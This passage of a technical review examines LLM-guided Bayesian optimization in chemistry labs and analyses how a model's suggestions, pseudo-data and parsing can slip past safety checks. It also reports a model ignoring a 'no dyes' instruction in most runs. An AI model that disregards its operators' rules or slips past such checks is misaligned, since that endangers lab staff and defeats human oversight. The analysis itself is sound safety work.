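This is enough to change which experiment the laboratory runs. In the earlier example with a best yield of 77%, condition B had a predicted yield of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Its expected improvement was 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 for condition A. If the language model recommends a small region around B with a confidence of 0.5, B's predicted yield rises by 4 points to 74%. Its expected improvement becomes 1.9, so the laboratory runs B instead of A. The language model has the most influence where the laboratory has the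 least data. If earlier experiments near B had already reduced the standard deviation to 2 points, the same recommendation would raise B's predicted yield by only 1 point.

The LGBO team tested the method in the laboratory on the electrolyte of an iron–chromium flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid. The optimizer adjusted the ingredient concentrations to improve a score based on viscosity and conductivity. LGBO passed 90% of the best observed score by the sixth round, while ordinary Bayesian optimization and an earlier hybrid, LLAMBO, needed more than ten rounds. Both hybrids started from the same two points, which the language model had suggested, so the starting points alone cannot explain LGBO's lead over LLAMBO. In a separate test, which replayed data from a chromatography instrument with six settings, the team replaced the model's regions with random ones of the same size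 and confidence. The search became slower, which suggests that the model's choice of regions mattered.

The membership proof covers every round of LGBO except the two starting points, which the language model chooses directly. LGBO defines the preferred region as part of X and tells the model to respect the bounds. If the model ignored them in a later round and the software did not clip its recommendation, the next experiment would still be inside X, but the recommendation could push the search toward the edge. For example, if X ends at 80 °C, the model recommends 110 °C, and the kernel is a bell curve with a length scale of 20 °C, an untrained surrogate's prediction rises about seven times as much at 80 °C as at 60 °C. This makes the next experiment more likely to be at the limit, where a small overshoot by the heater matters most.

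### Features trained on yields

A language model can also influence which conditions the surrogate treats as similar. The simplest approach is to describe each set of conditions in text, use the language model to convert the description into an embedding (a long list of numbers), and calculate the kernel from the distances between embeddings. A general-purpose model may place two sets of conditions close together because their descriptions read alike, even if the reactions behave very differently.

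Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, address this by retraining part of the language model during the search. They adjust its trainable weights φ and the kernel's settings θ together to maximize the log marginal likelihood, a measure of how well the Gaussian process explains the results so far:

L(θ, φ) = −½ (yᵀ K⁻¹ y + log |K| + n log 2π).

Here y and K are the measured yields and the kernel table, as before, and n is the number of experiments. The first term penalizes a kernel that makes the measured yields unlikely, for example by treating two conditions as nearly identical when one gave 90% and the other 5%. The second term penalizes a kernel so flexible that it could fit almost any yields. Training therefore tends to move conditions with similar yields closer together and conditions with different yields further apart.

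The test used 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions that make five products, or about 790 per product. Each search began with ten reactions from the lower-yielding half and then ran 50 more. With fixed embeddings from T5, a general-purpose language model, the optimizer found 24% of the top 5% of reactions. Retraining raised this to 43%, compared with 38% for a numerical fingerprint designed for reactions. Since each product has about 40 reactions in the top 5%, the optimizer found roughly 17 of them instead of 10. The retrained embeddings also separated high-yielding reactions of aryl iodides from lower-yielding reactions of aryl chlorides, which is consistent with iodides usually being more reactive.

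The retraining changes K and therefore both the mean and the uncertainty of each prediction, but it adds nothing to X.

### A language model as the surrogate

*Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a language model. Each candidate in the search space is a written procedure for making and testing a catalyst. To predict a candidate's performance, the program finds the five most similar finished experiments and puts them and their results in the prompt. It then calculates a mean and an uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to different numerical answers. The model learns from the examples in the prompt (in-context learning), so it doesn't need retraining after each experiment.

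Querying the model about every candidate in a large pool would be slow and expensive, so the program first prompts it to write a new procedure that should perform slightly better than the best one so far. The model is most likely to invent something impossible or dangerous at this step, but the laboratory never runs the invented procedure. The program uses it as a search query, retrieves similar procedures from the pool and scores only those. If the invented procedure is bad, the search may retrieve poor candidates and waste a round, but all of them come from X.

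Ramos's group first tested the method on about 12,800 recorded experiments that turn methane into larger hydrocarbons. After 30 new experiments, GPT-4o had on average reached the 12th-best procedure in the pool, compared with the 33rd-best for a Gaussian process that used the same text features. When the group randomly reassigned the results to the procedures, the method did no better than random search, which suggests that its earlier success depended on a connection between the descriptions and the results.

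In the laboratory, the group looked for catalysts that convert carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Within six experiments, the method came close to the highest yield that thermodynamics allows, searching a pool of 3,720 platinum-based candidates. In a harder pool of 360,000 possible experiments on three-metal catalysts, it found one with an 18% yield within ten experiments. The group had limited this second pool to abundant and safe metals when they built it, before the language model scored anything.

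### Dividing the space and inventing data

*ChemBOMAS* uses language models in two places. GPT-4o, with access to literature and databases, first ranks the variables by likely importance. It then sorts the options for each variable into groups with similar properties, such as ligands of similar size. Each combination of one group per variable defines a subspace, and together the subspaces cover X. A search algorithm picks the subspaces that look most promising, and the optimizer maximizes its acquisition function over the untested conditions within them.

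The team trained the other, smaller language model on about 50,000 reactions and then on real yields for 1% of the conditions in each test dataset. It predicts a yield for every untested condition. These predictions, called pseudo-data, enter the Gaussian process alongside the real measurements. As real results arrive, the program deletes pseudo-data for similar conditions. It also randomly discards some of the rest, mainly points with high predicted yields, to encourage wider exploration.

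The predictions explain little of the variation in yield (R² of only 0.13 to 0.20), but they still helped the optimizer. On a dataset of about 5,000 Suzuki coupling conditions, the full system found the best yield, 96%, in its third round. Without pseudo-data it reached 83% in 40 rounds, and without the division into subspaces it reached 89%. A rough guide to the good regions is evidently enough to find a high yield, because the real experiments correct its mistakes.

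The team also optimized a palladium-catalysed coupling for a pharmaceutical company. The system found conditions with a 96% yield in its second round, compared with 15% for a chemist who varied one setting at a time. In the first round, a program sampled 14 sets of conditions evenly from the language model's groups, without using the optimizer. Those conditions lie in X only if the groups contain nothing but the listed options. The model could invent a solvent while sorting, so the software should check every group against the original list.

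*ChemBOMAS* acknowledges that it has no explicit safety constraints and could recommend hazardous conditions. Its laboratory search included heating mixtures of water and organic solvent to 120 °C in tightly capped tubes. Pressure builds in these tubes because 120 °C is above water's boiling point at atmospheric pressure. This is fairly routine with 2 millilitres of liquid, but the search does not represent pressure, so the optimizer would rank the same conditions just as highly for a much larger vessel.

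### More experiments on uncovered hazards

The membership proof does not distinguish among the conditions in X. If some of them are hazardous in ways the constraints don't cover, a prior can change how often the laboratory runs them.

Suppose X contains 800 conditions, of which 40 are uncovered hazards. Thirty experiments chosen at random from X would include 1.5 hazards on average. Now suppose a language model's utility function restricts the first 30 experiments to the top 15%, which is 120 conditions, and all 40 hazards are among them. Thirty random choices from this set would include 10 hazards on average. The optimizer does not choose at random, so the real number could be higher or lower, but the cut-off makes hazards almost seven times as common among the conditions it can choose.

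This could happen when the conditions that increase the yield also increase the danger. If the chemists had not capped the methylhydrazine in the reaction described earlier, surveying the model only about which experiment would give the higher yield could have directed the optimizer toward the largest excess, even if all the model's answers were correct.

A prior can also reduce the danger. A language model that correctly interprets "anhydrous" would steer the first Grignard experiments away from water. But under Patel's schedule, this protection ends after 40 experiments, when every wet condition becomes available again. Those conditions are still untested, so the surrogate is very uncertain about them, and an acquisition function that rewards uncertainty may select one. In Hickman and colleagues' terms, a fading prior is a soft constraint. If a language model's prior reveals a real hazard,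 a chemist should exclude that hazard with a fixed rule.

Ramos and colleagues similarly write that the safety of their own method depends critically on how people construct and constrain the design space, and they name thermal runaway as a possible result of poorly chosen operating conditions. They recommend compatibility checks and expert review before anyone finalizes the candidate set.

### Invented measurements in a safety surrogate

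The proof also doesn't cover outcome constraints, such as keeping the peak temperature below 100 °C. The optimizer has to use a surrogate to estimate which conditions meet such a constraint, for example by permitting all conditions with at least a 95% chance of staying below the limit. Anything that changes the surrogate therefore changes which conditions count as safe.

The hybrids above use a language model to supply priors, features or pseudo-data for surrogates of yield or another measure of performance. None does this for a safety surrogate, though it would be a natural next step because a safety surrogate also starts with little or no data.

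Suppose a surrogate predicts a peak temperature of 85 °C at some untested condition, with a standard deviation of 20 °C. The chance of staying below 100 °C is then Φ(15/20), or 77%, and a 95% threshold excludes the condition. A language model now predicts a peak of 85 °C there, and the software adds this number to the data as if it were a measurement. If the software assumes an error with standard deviation τ, the new variance is

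σ_new² = σ² τ² / (σ² + τ²).

The predicted peak remains 85 °C because the invented value agrees with it. The table shows what happens to the uncertainty.

| Data added at the condition | Standard deviation | Chance of staying below 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 °C | 77% |
| One invented value, assumed error 5 °C | 4.9 °C | 99.9% |
| One invented value, assumed error 40 °C | 17.9 °C | 80% |
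| Ten invented values, assumed error 40 °C each | 10.7 °C | 92% |

With an assumed error of 5 °C, which might be reasonable for a real measurement, the condition now easily passes the 95% threshold, although nobody has measured anything. SafeOpt would be vulnerable too. A version that requires the margin to stay positive after subtracting two standard deviations would have rejected the condition before, because 15 − 40 is negative, but would now certify it as safe, because 15 − 9.7 is positive.

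An assumed error of 40 °C is more realistic. It reduces the variance by 20%, which is about right for a predictor with an R² of 0.20, like the better yield predictions in *ChemBOMAS*. One such value hardly changes the result, but ten raise the chance to 92% because the formula treats their errors as independent. Values from the same language model probably share the same mistakes, so the tenth adds almost no information. A system that generates pseudo-data for every untested condition would have this problem throughout the search space.

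The same mistake is much less serious in ordinary yield optimization. If invented data make the surrogate too confident about a poor condition, the laboratory runs it, gets a low yield and corrects the surrogate. With a safety surrogate, the laboratory may discover the error only when an accident happens.

Learned features can shrink the uncertainty without any invented data. Suppose the surrogate initially predicts a peak of 85 °C for each of two solvents, again with a standard deviation of 20 °C, and the laboratory then measures 70 °C in the first. If the kernel gives the two solvents a correlation of 0.3, the prediction for the second falls to 80.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 19.1 °C and an 85% chance of staying below 100 °C. If training on yields has moved the solvents close enough together to raise their correlation to 0.95, the same measurement lowers the prediction to 70.8 °C,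 with a standard deviation of 6.2 °C and a chance above 99.99% of staying below the limit. But similar yields do not imply similar hazards, and the second solvent could be the one that reacts violently with the base.

Training the features on peak temperatures instead of yields would be better but may not solve the problem. The first experiments in a careful campaign are mild and probably have similar peak temperatures. Training could therefore move most conditions close together in feature space and make the surrogate confident before it has any data from the dangerous region.

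A language model used as the safety surrogate could underestimate its uncertainty. Ramos and colleagues multiplied their model's uncertainties by five, a factor they tuned on 25 of the methane experiments, and they caution against assuming that it will suit other tasks. If a model predicts a peak of 90 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the calculated chance of staying below 100 °C is 99.4%. If the correct standard deviation is five times as large, the chance is only 69%.

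A language model's prior on yield can make the optimizer choose a riskier experiment even when the safety surrogate is correct. Suppose two conditions each have an expected improvement of 5 percentage points, and their chances of staying within the limit are 95% and 50%. Constrained expected improvement multiplies these values, giving scores of 4.75 and 2.5, so the laboratory runs the safer condition. If the prior doubles the riskier condition's score to 5, the laboratory runs that one instead, despite its 50% chance of exceeding the limit. Requiring at least a 95% chance of staying within the limit would prevent this, because the optimizer would exclude the riskier condition before comparing scores.

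Whether such an experiment counts as a leak depends on what the safety reviewers approved. If they approved every condition in X, the experiment is inside the envelope, and the reviewers failed to exclude the danger. If they approved only conditions that the surrogate rates as at least 95% safe, invented data that raise the rating have loosened the envelope, which is a leak. A laboratory can prevent this by fitting the safety surrogate only to real measurements, with a kernel that the language model does not influence, and by applying the threshold before any prior on yield. The language model can then still affect which experiments the laboratory runs, and so which real measurements the surrogate is fitted to.

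## What happens when the language model names the experiments to run?

In some hybrids, the language model proposes complete experiments, with a value for every variable. The membership proof does not cover these experiments, because the optimizer did not find them by searching X. They stay inside the safety envelope only if the software checks them. Whether the check works depends on when the software runs it and what it does with a suggestion that fails.

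### LLAMBO

In 2024, Tennison Liu and colleagues published LLAMBO, an early hybrid that keeps the steps of Bayesian optimization but uses a language model for most of them. They built it to tune the settings of machine-learning programs, where a bad suggestion wastes only computer time.

The program first describes the task in a prompt and asks for starting points, which it runs. In each later round, the prompt lists the results so far and asks for settings that would reach a target. For a yield, the target would be

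y_target = y_best + a (y_best − y_worst),

where the user sets a. With a best yield of 77%, a worst yield of 5% and a = 0.1, the model would have to suggest conditions that give about 84%. The program then asks the model several times to predict each candidate's result and calculates expected improvement from the mean and spread of the answers. It runs the candidate with the highest value. The acquisition function therefore never searches X and only compares candidates that the model wrote.

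### Ranked candidates and direct runs

The phrase "the language model suggests candidates" can describe two different designs. In one, the optimizer ranks the model's candidates. If C is the model's list, the program runs

x_next = argmax over x in C of the acquisition function.

In the other, the laboratory runs every point the model names.

Ranking removes candidates that look unproductive, but not forbidden ones. In the earlier example with β = 2, condition A had an upper confidence bound of 82 and condition B had 86. If A is at 70 °C, B is at 110 °C, and the laboratory's limit is 80 °C, the optimizer still picks B. The score may even be higher for candidates beyond the limit, because the surrogate is most uncertain far from the data. The membership proof applies again only if the program deletes every candidate outside X before ranking.

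Warm-start points, the first experiments that the language model proposes from prior knowledge, usually go straight to the laboratory. The acquisition function is usually flat before the first result, so the optimizer has no basis for ranking them. A program could rank them with an informative prior, such as the one Patel's group built, or with a language model's own predictions. Otherwise, the language model controls the choice of experiments most directly at the start of the campaign, when chemists know least about the reaction.

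### How BORA hands over control

*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid that switches between the optimizer and the language model during a campaign. The user first fills in an "experiment card" with a description of the experiment, the variables and their bounds, and any other constraints in words. The language model uses this card to write five hypotheses about how to get a good result, each with a name, a rationale, a confidence level and one point to test. The program tests all five points and fits a Gaussian process to the results.

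In each later step, the program takes one of three actions:

- The optimizer picks the next experiment by expected improvement.
- The model reviews the results, revises its hypotheses and names new points, which the program runs directly.
- The optimizer proposes five points, and the model picks two of them to run.

The optimizer chooses the experiments until progress stalls, meaning that none of the last m optimizer steps improved the best result by at least 5%. The starting value of m is 2√d, rounded up, where d is the number of variables. With ten variables, m starts at 7.

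When progress stalls, the program averages the surrogate's uncertainty over 5,000 randomly chosen conditions and compares the average with the highest uncertainty it has recorded at any of them. If the average is more than 50% of that maximum, the language model names new points. Between 30% and 50%, the language model picks from the optimizer's five points. Below 30%, the optimizer continues alone.

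The program also adjusts m according to how well the model's interventions have worked. An intervention scores 1 if it beats the best previous result. Otherwise its score is

1 / (1 + exp(−r / |y_best|)),

where r is the best new result minus the previous best. If all the model's points yield nothing, r equals −y_best and the score is 0.27. The program's trust in the model is the average of the last three scores, including an optimistic starting value of 0.9. With ten variables, one completely failed first intervention lowers trust from 0.9 to 0.58 and raises m from 7 to 12, so the optimizer gets more time before the model can intervene again. Only the measured objective affects trust. A model that kept finding higher yields at dangerous peak temperatures would get a perfect score each time.

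Before running a point the model proposes, BORA checks that it is within the bounds, satisfies the constraints on the card and does not repeat an earlier experiment. During the warm start, BORA replaces invalid points with random ones. Later in the campaign, it asks the model to correct the error and allows three attempts. If all three fail, the optimizer chooses the next experiment. BORA does not clip invalid points to the nearest limit.

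These checks have to be in code because a model may not follow a written rule. In a 2026 follow-up, the Liverpool group told several models not to add dyes. OpenAI's o3 followed this instruction to the end in only 2 of 10 runs, while the newer GPT-5 did so in all 10. The card's constraints, such as the rule that the liquids must fit in a 5-millilitre vial, are also written as sentences. Someone has to rewrite each one as code, and the two versions may differ.

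When the model picks one of the optimizer's five points, it writes out that point's values and could copy one incorrectly. The bounds check would catch 750 °C in place of 75 °C, but not 57 °C. Asking only for the chosen point's number, from 1 to 5, would be safer.

### Results in simulated laboratories

Cissé's group tested BORA on two mathematical functions and four tasks they call real-world: positioning a solar panel, playing pétanque, growing sugar beet and producing hydrogen with a light-driven catalyst. All four were computer models. For the hydrogen task, the group fitted a Gaussian process to 1,119 measurements from an earlier robotic campaign and used its predictions in place of new experimental results. The tests therefore measured how well BORA searches without testing how safely it would control a reactor.

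Each method was run ten times per task, with 105 experiments per run. BORA used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. On the hydrogen task, BORA's cumulative regret (the gap between each result and the best achievable one, summed over the campaign) was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, an optimizer with a fixed prior. BORA beat ColaBO on five of the six tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). When the language model chose every experiment on the hydrogen task, it started well and then stalled, and BORA's best result was up to 67% higher than the language model's.

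The results changed with stronger models. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the hydrogen task with newer models and 150 simulated experiments per run. The highest possible rate was 28.37 micromoles per hour. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Batch size | Best rate after 25 experiments | Best rate after 150 experiments | Runs that found the maximum |
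|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer alone | 10 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0 |
| o3 with optimizer | 10 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 4 |
| o3 alone | 10 | 11.0 | 26.2 | 9 |
| Optimizer alone | 1 | 1.1 | 19.1 | 0 |
| o3 with optimizer | 1 | 10.4 | 24.9 | 2 |
| o3 alone | 1 | 10.3 | 27.0 | 15 |

With batches of ten, the model named the first 50 experiments of each hybrid run, while the optimizer alone began with 50 random ones. This warm start explains only part of the gap. When o3 alone and the optimizer alone began with the same 50 points, o3 averaged 24.6 after 150 experiments and the optimizer averaged 12.0.

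In the running example, by contrast, the language model without a surrogate stalled far below the optimum. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu also found that standard optimizers consistently beat agents built on openly available language models in tasks from genetics and molecular design. Randomly shuffling the experimental results did not change the agents' performance. An agent that does not respond to results would be a poor choice for a reactor, because it might propose the same conditions again after an overheated run. In the hydrogen study, o3 did respond to results. The group deliberately gave it bad advice, including a recommendation to add dyes, and it at least partly recovered in 19 of 20 runs.

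If o3's strong results hold in real laboratories, chemists will have a good reason to let models name more experiments. The optimizer's search would then protect fewer experiments, and more would depend on the software's checks.

In the supplement to the follow-up, Cissé and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, BORA's average uncertainty falls below the 30% threshold after a finite number of steps, and from then on BORA is an ordinary Bayesian optimizer. The proof does not give the number of steps, so a campaign of 150 experiments could end before this happens. In one of the original hydrogen runs, the model's repeated interventions raised the average uncertainty. Another hybrid, LLINBO, can replace a model's suggestion as soon as it scores too far below the optimizer's choice.

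### From text to instrument

Suppose a laboratory uses a language model to suggest the conditions and solvent for a Suzuki coupling. The model recommends 75 °C in 2-MeTHF, a relative of THF that boils at about 80 °C. Software then has to convert this text into instrument commands, and each conversion can change the experiment.

The program first has to parse the values from the model's answer. If the answer contains "70–75 °C", a badly written parser could return 70, 75 or 7075. The 7075 is easy to catch, but a missing value may not be. For a Grignard reaction, a model might leave out the water fraction because the reaction needs dry solvent. If the program fills the gap with the middle of the permitted range, half of the solvent will be water, and the suggestion will still pass the check that it lies inside the box. A missing value should therefore make the whole suggestion invalid.

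Units cause similar problems. A model that means 60 °C might write 140, the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The running example's box allows 140 °C, so the program would accept it. The BORA paper's table of variables mistakenly gives the amount of solid catalyst in grams, with a range of 1 to 5, although the robot dispensed milligrams. In one comment, the model also describes 1.5 millilitres of a cysteine solution as "1.50 g/L". The solution contained 100 grams per litre, so the concentration in a 5-millilitre mixture would be 30 grams per litre. This did no harm because the program used only the number 1.5, but a chemist who followed the comment would have used a twentieth of the intended concentration.

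The program then has to match each chemical name to an entry in its list. If 2-MeTHF is not on the list, a program that looks for similar spellings might choose THF. At atmospheric pressure, 75 °C is below the boiling point of 2-MeTHF but above that of THF. If the program checked the temperature before it matched the name, it would approve 75 °C for 2-MeTHF and then run the experiment in THF.

Real campaigns often include ingredients with similar names. The robotic system in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues) had four kinds of titanium dioxide among its ingredients, with two crystal structures and two particle sizes, so a model that wrote only "TiO2" would not specify which one to use.

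BORA's hydrogen task shows how a poorly chosen label can mislead a model. The experiment card calls one dye "AcidRed871_0gL", which evidently joins Acid Red 87 to a concentration of 1.0 grams per litre. The paper's table lists it as "Acid Red 871". Acid Red 87 is another name for eosin Y, but in the follow-up, one model's final report recommended testing eosin Y as a more robust alternative if "acid red 871" degraded, apparently without identifying them as the same dye.

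Rounding can also break a rule that the original values satisfied. The hydrogen robot dispensed liquids in steps of 0.25 millilitres into a 5-millilitre vial. Three liquids of 1.65 millilitres each fit, with a total of 4.95 millilitres. Rounding each to the nearest step, 1.75 millilitres, raises the total to 5.25, which is too much for the vial. For some of the competing methods, Cissé's group generated random points, scaled them to satisfy the volume limit, and then rounded them to the permitted steps. The rounded volumes can exceed the limit if the program rounds to the nearest step instead of rounding down.

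The membership test needs careful wording because a parsing error can produce the special value "not a number". Most programming languages treat any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value as false. A rule that rejects temperatures above 80 °C would therefore let it through, while a rule that accepts only temperatures from 0 to 80 °C would stop it.

Finally, the software sends commands to the instruments, which often involves another conversion. The robot in Yeow's study, for example, dispensed liquids by weight, so a requested volume had to be converted to a mass. The instruments must also be connected to the right bottles. That laboratory diluted its platinum solution from 84 to 0.0072 milligrams per millilitre. If someone connected the undiluted bottle, a command for 0.5 millilitres would pass every software check and deliver almost 12,000 times the intended amount of platinum.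 Preventing this requires checking the bottle itself, for example by scanning a barcode.

The membership test has to come after the last conversion because the laboratory runs the converted point, and a conversion can move a point out of X. Rounding to the nearest step and matching names by spelling can both do this. An early test is still useful because it lets the model correct its mistakes, but the software should also test the exact values it is about to send.

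### What to do with an invalid suggestion

When a suggestion fails the test, the program can reject it, ask the model again, clip it or move it to the nearest member of X. For example, a suggestion to run the Suzuki coupling at 180 °C fails if the software uses the published box from the running example, which ends at 150 °C.

| Treatment | What the laboratory runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
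| Reject | Nothing, or a substitute | The substitute may be worse than the suggestion |
| Ask again | A corrected suggestion, if the model provides one | Repeated attempts may get past a faulty check |
| Clip | The same conditions at 150 °C | Every excessive temperature becomes the hottest permitted run |
| Nearest member | The same conditions at 150 °C | The result depends on how the program measures distance |

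Clipping is easy to program, and the result is always inside the box, but neither the model nor the optimizer chose the clipped experiment on its merits. The model might have proposed 180 °C to finish the reaction in two minutes. By the rule of thumb that reactions double in speed with every 10 °C, the reaction would be eight times slower at the box's upper limit of 150 °C, so two minutes would probably be too short. The optimizer did not compare 150 °C with other temperatures either, so the laboratory would have no reason to expect a good yield. The solvent could also boil, because pure THF needs about 8 bar to stay liquid at 150 °C and the box allows pressures as low as 1 bar.

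Clipping also hides errors. If the model wrote 70 °C in kelvin, as 343, the program would clip it to 150 °C too. A mild experiment would become the hottest one permitted, and nobody would notice the mistake unless the program recorded the original text. The program also has to give the surrogate the temperature that the laboratory used, or the surrogate will pair the result with the wrong temperature.

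In the running example, the laboratory's reviewers approved only temperatures up to 80 °C. If the software still contains the published limit of 150 °C, it clips a suggestion of 180 °C to 150 °C, which turns a harmless out-of-space suggestion into a leak. With the correct limit, it would clip the suggestion to 80 °C, which is approved. Clipping each variable separately still fails when the temperature limit depends on the solvent. Under the earlier limits of 100 °C in water and 66 °C in THF, for example, it could produce THF at 100 °C. The program therefore has to test clipped points as well.

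Moving a suggestion to the nearest member of X works for such rules, but "nearest" can be arbitrary. If X is a box, the nearest point under the usual distance measures is the clipped one. With the solvent rule, a suggestion of THF at 95 °C could become THF at just under 66 °C or water at 95 °C, depending on how many degrees the program treats as equal to a change of solvent. If it treats all solvents as equally different, a solvent missing from the list has no single nearest neighbour, and the choice might depend on the order of the list. Ramos and colleagues make the choice less arbitrary by scoring several neighbours of the model's invented procedure instead of taking the nearest one.

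Asking again gives the model a chance to correct a unit or reconsider the whole experiment. A 180 °C run for two minutes could become a 75 °C run for an hour. However, a model told only that 180 °C exceeds the limit may answer 150 °C, which has the same effect as clipping. Retries also give a faulty check more chances to accept a forbidden suggestion. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of forbidden suggestions and the model submits four of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. A limit on attempts, such as BORA's limit of three, is therefore useful for safety as well as cost.

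Rejecting a suggestion is the simplest option, but the program still needs another experiment to run in its place. Once the optimizer has data, it is a natural source of replacements. During a warm start, BORA uses random points, which can waste much of the budget. In one run of the follow-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly failed to format its starting points, so the program ran 50 random experiments. The best rate in that run was 9.25, compared with an average of 20.7 for the same model.

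Random substitutes can also be more dangerous than the suggestions they replace. Suppose a model proposes a dry Grignard reaction but omits a bracket, so the program substitutes a random point from the published box. About 98% of such points contain enough water to destroy all the reagent. The program would then have rejected a sensible experiment over its format and run a hazardous one, because none of its checks cover that hazard. A short list of mild starting experiments, approved by chemists before the campaign, would be a safer substitute.

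## Does a "no-harm" guarantee for the search also limit chemical hazard?

Some hybrids come with a proof that even a very bad language model cannot ruin the search in the long run. Researchers often call this a "no-harm" guarantee, but it covers only regret, the gap between the best achievable yield and the yield obtained, and puts no limit on fires, burst reactors or injuries. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for a hybrid in which the language model proposes complete experiments.

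### Three ways to use a suggestion

In each round of LLINBO, the language model proposes one point, x_LLM, and the optimizer selects x_GP, the point in X with the highest upper confidence bound. Chang and colleagues offer three rules for deciding what to run.

The first, called Transient, is a weighted coin toss. With probability p_t the laboratory runs the optimizer's point in round t, and otherwise it runs the model's. The probability p_t rises toward 1, so the model gradually loses its say. In most of the group's tests,

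p_t = min(t²/T, 1),

where T is the number of rounds. With T = 100, the chance of running the model's point is 99% in round 1, 75% in round 5, 19% in round 9 and zero from round 10 onward. These chances add up to 6.15, so the laboratory should expect to run about six model-chosen points, all within the first nine rounds. The surrogate screens none of them. The model also picks the starting experiments, one for each variable, so a search with ten variables would run about 16 unscreened suggestions in total.

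Under the second rule, Justify, the surrogate can reject the model's point. The laboratory runs it only if

UCB(x_LLM) > UCB(x_GP) − ψ_t,

where ψ_t is a tolerance that shrinks over time. Otherwise it runs the optimizer's point. Suppose β is 2, the optimizer's point scores 92 and the tolerance is 3, so a suggestion needs a score above 89. A condition with a predicted yield of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points scores 90 and passes. A condition with a predicted yield of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points scores only 84 and fails.

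This makes sense for a search, because the second condition will almost certainly not beat the best one, while the first might. It is the wrong way round for safety, because the surrogate is most uncertain about conditions unlike any the laboratory has tried, and chemists also know least about heat and pressure under those conditions. In the group's tests, the tolerance in round 1 equals the surrogate's standard deviation at the model's own suggestion. Uncertainty therefore helps that first suggestion in two ways, by raising its score and by lowering the threshold it must meet.

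The third rule, Constrained, uses the suggestion to change the surrogate for one round. The program treats the model's point as one that might beat the highest predicted yield anywhere in X. It draws random yields for that point from the surrogate's distribution and keeps only those above that highest prediction. Each kept value becomes an imaginary measurement, and the program averages the resulting predictions. It then runs the condition in X with the highest upper confidence bound and discards the imaginary values.

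In the earlier example, condition A had a predicted yield of 78% and condition B had 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Suppose A has the highest prediction and the model suggests B. About 16% of the draws at B exceed 78%, and those draws average 82%. If the program treats them as exact, its prediction for B rises from 70% to 82%. If no draw exceeds the highest prediction, the program ignores the suggestion. The number of draws falls from 10,000 in round 1 to 100 in round 10 and 4 in round 50, when a suggestion like B has only an even chance of affecting the search.

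Constrained always runs a point that the optimizer found by searching X, so the membership proof covers every round after the starting experiments. This matters for safety because the other two rules, Transient and Justify, can send the model's own point to the laboratory.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that the function linking conditions to yield has a norm of at most B. This norm measures the function's size and how sharply it varies relative to the smoothness built into the kernel. Because the theorem also assumes that the kernel's values are at most 1, the function always lies between −B and B, and no run can fall short of the best result by more than 2B. The second assumption is that the measurement noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under some normal distribution.

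The third assumption is that the language model, or agent, is admissible, which means that every point it names is already in X. The theorem assumes nothing about the quality of those points, so the model could be uninformed or could even pick the worst condition every time.

For Transient, Chang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the cumulative regret R_T, summed over all T rounds, satisfies

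R_T ≤ 2β_T √(4(T + 2)γ_T) + 2B [Σ(1 − p_t) + √((T/2) ln(2/δ))].

The first term covers the optimizer's rounds. γ_T is the most information that T experiments could give the surrogate. Each run at an uncertain condition reduces the uncertainty there, which limits how often the optimizer can be badly wrong. The second term covers the model's rounds and assigns each one the worst-case value, 2B. The sum is the expected number of such rounds, and the square root allows for unlucky coin tosses.

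An adversarial model can therefore make each of its turns as bad as possible, but it cannot get more turns. If the expected number of turns grows no faster than √T, neither does the second term, so its contribution to the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, which is what "sublinear" regret means. This guarantee requires the model's share of the rounds to keep shrinking. If the model kept 10% of the rounds in the Suzuki coupling, where the best yield is 95%, an adversary could add an average of 9.5 percentage points of regret per round, however long the campaign lasted.

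Justify needs a different argument because the model can keep making suggestions that pass. The regret of any point that passes is at most

ψ_t + 2β_t σ(x_t),

where σ(x_t) is the surrogate's standard deviation at that point before the run. An adversary can exploit uncertainty to get a bad point accepted, as the first condition in the example showed. But the laboratory then runs the point and learns the yield, so the same trick works less well next time. For Constrained, the proof shows that the imaginary measurements can distort the surrogate only by a limited amount, and the bound has a similar form with extra logarithmic factors.

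The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. It requires calculating β_t from B and the noise level, which a laboratory rarely knows, and the group's experiments used a simpler formula. The bound also depends on the kernel. By standard results on γ_T, it is sublinear for the smooth bell-curve kernel. For the rougher kernel in the group's experiments (Matérn-5/2), it is sublinear only with four or fewer variables, and the running example has six.

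The regret bound is also weak for short campaigns. With T = 100, its first term alone exceeds the regret of 100 worst-possible runs once γ_T is above about 25. If the kernel treats the 100 conditions as nearly unrelated, γ_T is about 34, and the theorem rules out no outcome. LLINBO may still search well, but the theorem guarantees little for a campaign of the usual length in chemistry.

### Regret and hazard

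The theorem omits the safety envelope in two ways. First, it assumes that suggestions lie in X but does not enforce this. If a model suggested 110 °C to a laboratory with a limit of 80 °C, the assumption would be false and the theorem would no longer apply. Without a check, Transient could send the suggestion straight to the reactor. Justify might also accept it, since high uncertainty would raise the suggestion's score.

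According to the appendix, the group's own program handles this by projecting any suggestion outside X onto X. For a box, this means clipping, with all the drawbacks described earlier. The proof does not guarantee this protection, and the pseudocode in the original version does not include the projection step, so a laboratory that wrote its own program from the pseudocode could easily leave it out.

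The other omission would remain even with perfect checks, because regret does not measure danger. The regret is 95 points whether a Suzuki mixture stays cold and gives no product or the tube bursts and the product is lost. Some dangerous experiments have almost no regret. Without the chemists' cap on methylhydrazine, for example, an optimizer would have scored the hazardous excess as a success.

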